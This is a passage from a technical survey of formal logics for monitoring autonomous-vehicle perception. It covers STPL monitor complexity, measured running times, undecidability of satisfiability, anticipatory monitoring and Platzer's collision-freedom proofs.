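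The monitor of Hekmatnejad and colleagues keeps a table with one cell for each combination. For formulas that don't treat boxes as regions, and that meet a restriction explained below, its running time is at most proportional to

nᵏ × v × s × m²,

where v is the number of freeze variables (or 1 if there are none), s is the number of subformulas and m is the number of frames. The square arises because the monitor considers every frame that a freeze variable might have stored and, for each of these, every later frame.

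Many of the combinations are wasted effort. In "for every b, if a = b", at most one b can match each a, so of the 400 pairs among 20 objects at most 20 matter. A monitor that looked up the identifier directly could skip the other 380, but the published algorithm tries them all. This shortcut doesn't help when a requirement compares two different objects. For example, any two cars that come within 3 metres of each other must later be more than 10 metres apart:

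(13) □∀a. ∀b. ((car(a) ∧ car(b) ∧ a ≠ b ∧ dist(a, b) < 3) → ◇(dist(a, b) > 10))

Here car(a) is short for C(a) = car, and dist(a, b) is the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

### Why full STPL is hard to monitor

Freeze variables can also multiply the cases a monitor has to check. In effect, □x means "for every frame x from now on" and ◇x means "there is a frame x from now on". If a formula uses several of these variables together, the monitor may have to consider every combination of frames.

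Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that monitoring full STPL is PSPACE-hard, because STPL contains TPTL, the older logic with freeze variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE and has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

A standard PSPACE-hard problem is to evaluate Boolean formulas with quantifiers, such as "for some p, for every q, p or not q". Freeze variables can express this formula over a recording with frames 0 to 5. Frames 1 and 2 stand for the two values of p, and frames 3 and 4 for those of q:

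z. ◇x. (1 ≤ F − z ≤ 2 ∧ □y. (3 ≤ F − z ≤ 4 → ◇(F − z = 5 ∧ (F − x = 4 ∨ F − y ≠ 2))))

The variable z stores frame 0. At frame 5, F − x = 4 means that x holds frame 1, which stands for "p is true", and F − y = 2 means that y holds frame 3, which stands for "q is true". Each further Boolean variable adds two frames and one freeze variable. A monitor that was fast for every STPL formula could therefore also evaluate every quantified Boolean formula quickly.

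Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a fragment they call almost arbitrarily nested (AAN). Inside the scope of a freeze, an AAN formula may not use any time or object variable from outside that scope. The translation above breaks this rule because it uses x and z inside the scope of y. The monitor can process the freeze variables in an AAN formula one at a time, starting with the innermost.

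Formulas (3), (4) and (6) are in the fragment, but the requirement that an object reappear on the side where it left is not, because it combines snapshots from two different frames. Some other formulas would be in the fragment after a small change. For example, the overlap requirement in *PerceMon* marks the frames of both boxes, but the second mark has no effect because the monitor already reads the second box in its own frame. Without that mark, the formula is AAN.

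The fragment is polynomial only if the number of nested object variables has a fixed limit. Take a single frame with one car and one pedestrian, and let the car stand for "true". The formula

∃a. ∀b. (C(a) = car ∨ C(b) ≠ car)

then expresses the same Boolean formula as before without any freeze variable, so it is AAN. Long chains of object quantifiers are therefore just as hard. In practice the chains are short, and the examples in the STPL paper use at most four or five object variables.

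Treating boxes as regions requires additional computation. An intersection of boxes is always a single box, so "spatial always" takes little computation however deeply it is nested. Unions can consist of many boxes, and intersecting them can multiply the number of pieces. Two regions of three boxes each can intersect in nine pieces, and intersecting the result with a third such region can give 27. Storing regions on a fixed-resolution grid prevents this exponential growth, although the constant factor is large.

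### Measured times

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the nᵏ estimate on their occlusion formula, which has three nested object variables. They altered driving recordings to contain a chosen number of objects and ran the monitor on 25 frames, using a laptop processor.

| Most objects in a frame | Combinations | Time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 0.060 s | – |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.441 s | 7.4 times |
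| 20 | 8,000 | 2.419 s | 5.5 times |
| 40 | 64,000 | 20.027 s | 8.3 times |

Doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by 2³ = 8. Over the whole range, the predicted factor is 512 and the measured factor is 334, so the estimate is somewhat too high but has the right order of magnitude.

Unaltered recordings show the effect of length. The shorter ones had at most 20 objects in a frame and the longer ones at most 24.

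| Requirement | Nested object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects stay inside a rectangle | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
| Some object shifts to the right | 2 | 0.132 s | 11.31 s |
| Every object keeps the same box, comparing identifiers | 2 | 1.25 s | 63.52 s |
| Every object keeps the same box, using spatial operators | 1 | 0.006 s | 0.176 s |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2.23 s | 46.88 s |

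Checking the second requirement should take about 92 times as long on a recording with eight times as many frames and slightly more objects, and it took 86 times as long when measured. The first requirement is frame-local, and checking it on the long recording takes less than a thousandth as long as checking the second.

The third and fourth rows express the same requirement for objects that stay in view. The slow version compares an old box with a new one. The fast version requires the intersection of all the object's boxes to equal their union, which holds only if the box never changes. It uses one object variable instead of two and runs about 360 times faster, though it still relies on the tracker to supply the right boxes.

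These times are for finished recordings. *PerceMon* runs alongside the perception system, and Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how long it took to process each new frame:

| Average number of objects | Object was in the previous frame | Boxes overlap between frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0070 ms | 0.0073 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Both formulas have two nested object variables, so going from 5 to 10 objects should multiply the monitoring time by four. The measured factors are 39 and 27, which the paper doesn't explain. The monitor still needs less than 1 percent of the 100 milliseconds between frames at 10 frames per second, but extrapolating to 40 objects would be risky because the larger increase is unexplained.

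*PerceMon* stores only as many frames as a formula can refer to. These two formulas refer back one frame. Formula (3) has a deadline of 3 seconds, so at 10 frames per second a verdict may require 30 more frames. Formula (6), which requires an object to keep its class, can't be checked with any fixed number of stored frames, because an identifier may return after a gap of any length. A program written for that one requirement could instead store the class of every identifier that has appeared.

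Live monitors for other rich logics have a similar limit. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) converts requirements with bounded deadlines into requirements about the past. Its monitor reports whether a requirement holds and by what margin. In one example, a signal must settle within 10 time units of a trigger and then stay within 0.5 of some constant value for 8 units. In the steadiest stretch after one trigger, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0, so it strays up to 0.625 from the midpoint and the margin is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. The logic quantifies over times and numerical values but not over objects, and its list of signals is fixed.

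### Whether any recording could satisfy a requirement

Satisfiability is useful to check before any data has been recorded. Two requirements may contradict each other, so no vehicle can meet both. A formula may also be impossible to violate, like the earlier requirement that compared an object's confidence with nine tenths of itself. A program that decides satisfiability would reveal that mistake by showing that the formula's negation is unsatisfiable.

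No such program can exist for all of STPL, because a recording can imitate a computation. Consider a simple computer program with two counters that it can increase by one, decrease by one or test for zero. No algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it eventually halts. Now let the number of cars in a frame be the value of the first counter and the number of pedestrians the value of the second, and let the class of one further object show the current instruction. A formula can require each frame to follow correctly from the previous one. For "increase the first counter", it requires that

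- every car is still present, and still a car, in the next frame, and
- exactly one car in the next frame is new.

The formula also requires the last frame to show the instruction "halt". Some recording satisfies the formula if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm that decides satisfiability would also decide whether the program halts.

First-order temporal logic, which combines object quantifiers with operators such as "always", is undecidable in general. According to *Analysis and Mechanisation of Decidable First-Order*, a project page from the University of Liverpool, the few decidable fragments known before 2000 were either very restricted or hard to use. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000) then introduced the monodic fragment in *Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logics*. In a monodic formula, any part that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free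 variable, meaning a variable whose quantifier lies outside that part.

| Formula | Object variables carried into a temporal operator | Monodic? |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Every pedestrian is clear in every frame | none | yes |
| (3) A close pedestrian moves away in time | a | yes |
| (4) No pedestrian stays close for too long | a | yes |
| (13) Two close cars move apart | a and b | **no** |

For (3) and (4), this assumes a fixed frame rate, so that a number of frames can replace the time variable x.

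Carrying two objects from frame to frame is dangerous because it can preserve a relation between them. A row of cars in which each car always has the same car in front can serve as a computer's memory, with one symbol per car and one step of the computation per frame. A formula that carries pairs of cars can require this order to stay fixed. A monodic formula, which carries at most one object at a time, can follow each car but cannot require it to keep the same car in front.

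The monodic restriction alone does not make satisfiability decidable, because classical first-order logic is undecidable even without temporal operators. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev reduce satisfiability of a monodic formula to satisfiability in a fragment of classical logic, so the formula's non-temporal part must be limited too. *On the computational complexity of decidable fragments of first-order linear temporal logics* (Hodkinson, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2003) shows that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete under each of three such limits: the formula has only one variable, it is monodic with two variables, or it is monodic with only monadic predicates, which describe one object at a time. EXPSPACE-complete means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

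"Is a pedestrian" and "is within 5 metres of the vehicle" are monadic, but "is within 3 metres of" relates two objects. Deadlines can raise the complexity further. If formulas can include "n frames from now" with n written in binary, the fragment becomes 2EXPSPACE-complete, one exponential higher. These methods also treat "closer than 2 metres" and "farther than 5 metres" as unrelated properties unless the formula includes a condition that they exclude each other.

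### What equality does

The counter construction never carries more than one object across a temporal operator. For example, "every car is still a car in the next frame" carries one. "Exactly one car is new" means that some car is new and any two new cars are equal, which compares two objects but only within one frame. The construction is therefore monodic. Its predicates are also monadic, so even the monodic fragment with only monadic predicates becomes undecidable when equality is added.

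Without equality, a formula cannot distinguish one new car from several with the same properties, so it cannot count them. Using a = b just to find an object again in a later frame does not cause this problem, because ordinary first-order temporal logic can carry the variable a into that frame instead. The problem arises when a formula compares two objects that it has selected separately.

The packed fragment is an exception. *Analysis and Mechanisation of Decidable First-Order* lists a 2002 paper by Hodkinson, *Monodic packed fragment with equality is decidable*. In a packed formula, a quantifier over several objects must come with conditions that relate every pair of them. Such a formula can make a claim about all pairs of cars that are close together, but not about all pairs of new cars, because two new cars may be unrelated. It therefore cannot express "exactly one new car".

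### Identifiers as registers

Demri and Lazić study a closely related logic in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*. Its formulas describe data words, sequences where each position has a letter from a finite alphabet and a value from an infinite set. A recording with exactly one detection per frame is such a word, with the class as the letter and the identifier as the value. The freeze operator stores the current value in a register, and a later part of the formula can test whether the value at another position equals the stored one. The register corresponds to an object variable in STPL, not to STPL's freeze variables, which store frames.

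| | One register | Two registers |
|---|---|---|
| Finite words, future operators only | decidable | undecidable |
| Finite words, future and past operators | undecidable | undecidable |
| Infinite words | undecidable | undecidable |

The one decidable case is of little practical use in general, because its running time has no primitive recursive bound, not even a tower of exponentials of some fixed height.

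A requirement about one tracked object needs one register, and (13) needs two, one for each car. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable in general for requirements that compare two tracked objects over time, even when each frame contains only one detection. Because STPL also has past operators, one carried variable is enough for undecidability. This doesn't conflict with the decidable monodic fragments, because a data word has exactly one value at each position, and expressing "exactly one" requires equality.

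The range of a quantifier also affects whether satisfiability is decidable. *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012) shows that satisfiability is undecidable even with a single register if formulas can also say "for some value seen so far" or "for every value still to come". *Reelay*'s quantifiers also cover values from earlier frames. This does not hinder monitoring, where the values are known, but it could make satisfiability harder to decide than if the quantifiers covered only the current frame.

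Because satisfiability is undecidable, no method can determine for every formula whether some recording satisfies it. A particular contradiction may still be easy to prove, and a program can search for a satisfying recording by trying larger and larger ones. The search will find one if it exists, but may never end if none does.

### Searching for possible traffic

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) limits this search. They divide the road into a grid and give each car a name. Their formulas can specify that a named car is in front of, behind or beside another, and can store a position to compare with a later one. Given a formula, a grid and a maximum sequence length, their program looks for sequences of positions that satisfy the formula. Engineers could use the results as test cases.

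Checking one sequence is cheap, with a running time proportional at most to the square of its length times the length of the formula. The number of sequences is the problem. Two cars on a grid of 15 cells have 15² = 225 possible arrangements in one frame, and sequences of up to three frames number

225 + 225² + 225³ = 11,441,475.

If each car can only stay where it is or move one cell forward, each arrangement has at most 2 × 2 = 4 successors, so the total falls to at most 225 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 4,725. Tulcan and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the sequences that fit such assumptions. In tests with a 10-minute limit, the program handled longer driving scenarios than a version that generated every sequence, except where there were no useful assumptions.

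Every named car has a position in every frame, so cars cannot appear or vanish. There is also no quantifier over cars, so an engineer who means "every car" has to write out the condition for each name. With these restrictions the search always ends, but if it finds nothing, we know only that no sequence of that length on that grid satisfies the formula.

### Verdicts before the recording ends

An anticipatory monitor reports a violation as soon as no possible continuation could satisfy the requirement, rather than after the violation has happened, as an ordinary monitor does. It therefore has to solve a satisfiability problem while it runs.

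*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that must always keep the cheapest concert ticket offered so far. Suppose the agent must also end up with a particular ticket that costs 100 euros. Once it selects one for 95 euros, it can't return to the 100-euro ticket without breaking the first rule, so an anticipatory monitor can report immediately that the combined requirement will fail.

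This kind of monitoring is undecidable even with simple arithmetic. Gianola and colleagues therefore identify decidable restricted cases that combine linear arithmetic with lookups in a fixed database. Their prototype uses an automaton to track the order of events and an SMT solver to check whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together.

The method covers formulas without quantifiers. New tickets may appear at any time, but a formula can refer to them only through a fixed list of variables, such as "the ticket on offer" and "the selected ticket". Similarly, a formula could refer to "the nearest pedestrian" but not to "every pedestrian". Facts about a ticket, such as its price, must also stay fixed. A lorry's length would fit this assumption, but its distance from the vehicle would have to be one of the changing variables.

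### A theorem about all cars

A monitor's verdict covers one recording. In quantified differential dynamic logic, Platzer proves statements about every possible run of a system. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state that the system α can reach. His main example has the form

(∀i, j. M(i, j)) → [cars] ∀i ≠ j. x(i) ≠ x(j),

where x(i) is the position of car i along the road. If all pairs of cars satisfy the condition M at the start, no two cars will ever be in the same place. M says that of any two cars, the one in front is at least as fast and has at least as much acceleration.

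The central step is short. Suppose car j is ahead of car i by a gap g, and let v and a be their speeds and accelerations. While the accelerations stay constant, the gap after t seconds is

g + (v(j) − v(i)) t + ½ (a(j) − a(i)) t².

Under M, neither added term is negative, so the gap never shrinks. The argument assumes only M about i and j, so it applies to every pair, however many cars there are. The full proof must also show that the cars' control programs preserve M when they change acceleration and when a new car joins.

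The theorem holds for any number of cars, runs of any length, and all real-valued positions rather than cells on a grid. Checking small groups of cars would not establish it. Platzer describes overlapping groups of four cars that are each safe on their own but can require incompatible manoeuvres from the cars they share, causing a crash.

However, the theorem is about a model in which the cars are points on a line and follow the given equations and control program exactly. Platzer also shows that proof in this logic has three independent sources of undecidability: the programs' discrete steps, the continuous motion, and changes in the number of cars and the links between them. His proof rules are complete relative to quantified differential equations, meaning that they could prove every true formula of the logic if one could settle every question about those equations. People have since used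 the approach to verify adaptive cruise control on motorways and distributed air traffic control.

Newer tools automate more of the work for systems with discrete steps. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) handles requirements that something good must eventually happen. In one example protocol, any number of programs take numbered tickets and wait for their turn. The requirement is that every waiting program eventually gets its turn, provided that each program runs again and again.

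The proof assumes that one program waits forever, then contradicts this using a quantity that decreases at every step but cannot decrease forever. The quantity combines the number of tickets ahead of the waiting program with timers that count down to future events, such as the next time a certain program runs. The user supplies this quantity and some supporting facts, and an SMT solver checks every step. A similar argument could show that, for any number of cars, every car waiting at a junction eventually crosses it, but not how soon.

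### Where identity comes from

| Work | Task | Can it say "every object"? | What makes it the same object later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | monitoring | yes | the tracker's identifier |
| Gianola and colleagues | anticipatory monitoring | no | a fixed key in the data |
| Tulcan and colleagues | bounded search | no | the car's name |
| *Timers and Rankings* | proof | yes | one domain for all states |
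| Platzer | proof | yes | one domain for all states |

In both proof methods, car i in one state is by definition the same car as car i in the next, so the model rules out mistaking one car for another. A proof of collision freedom therefore does not show whether a real car's perception system can tell its neighbours apart.

A monitor can check part of what such a proof assumes. M compares two cars at one moment, so it is frame-local. With 20 cars, a program can test all 190 pairs in each frame. But as with the time to collision, the result depends on the tracker if the perception system estimates speeds and accelerations from tracks.
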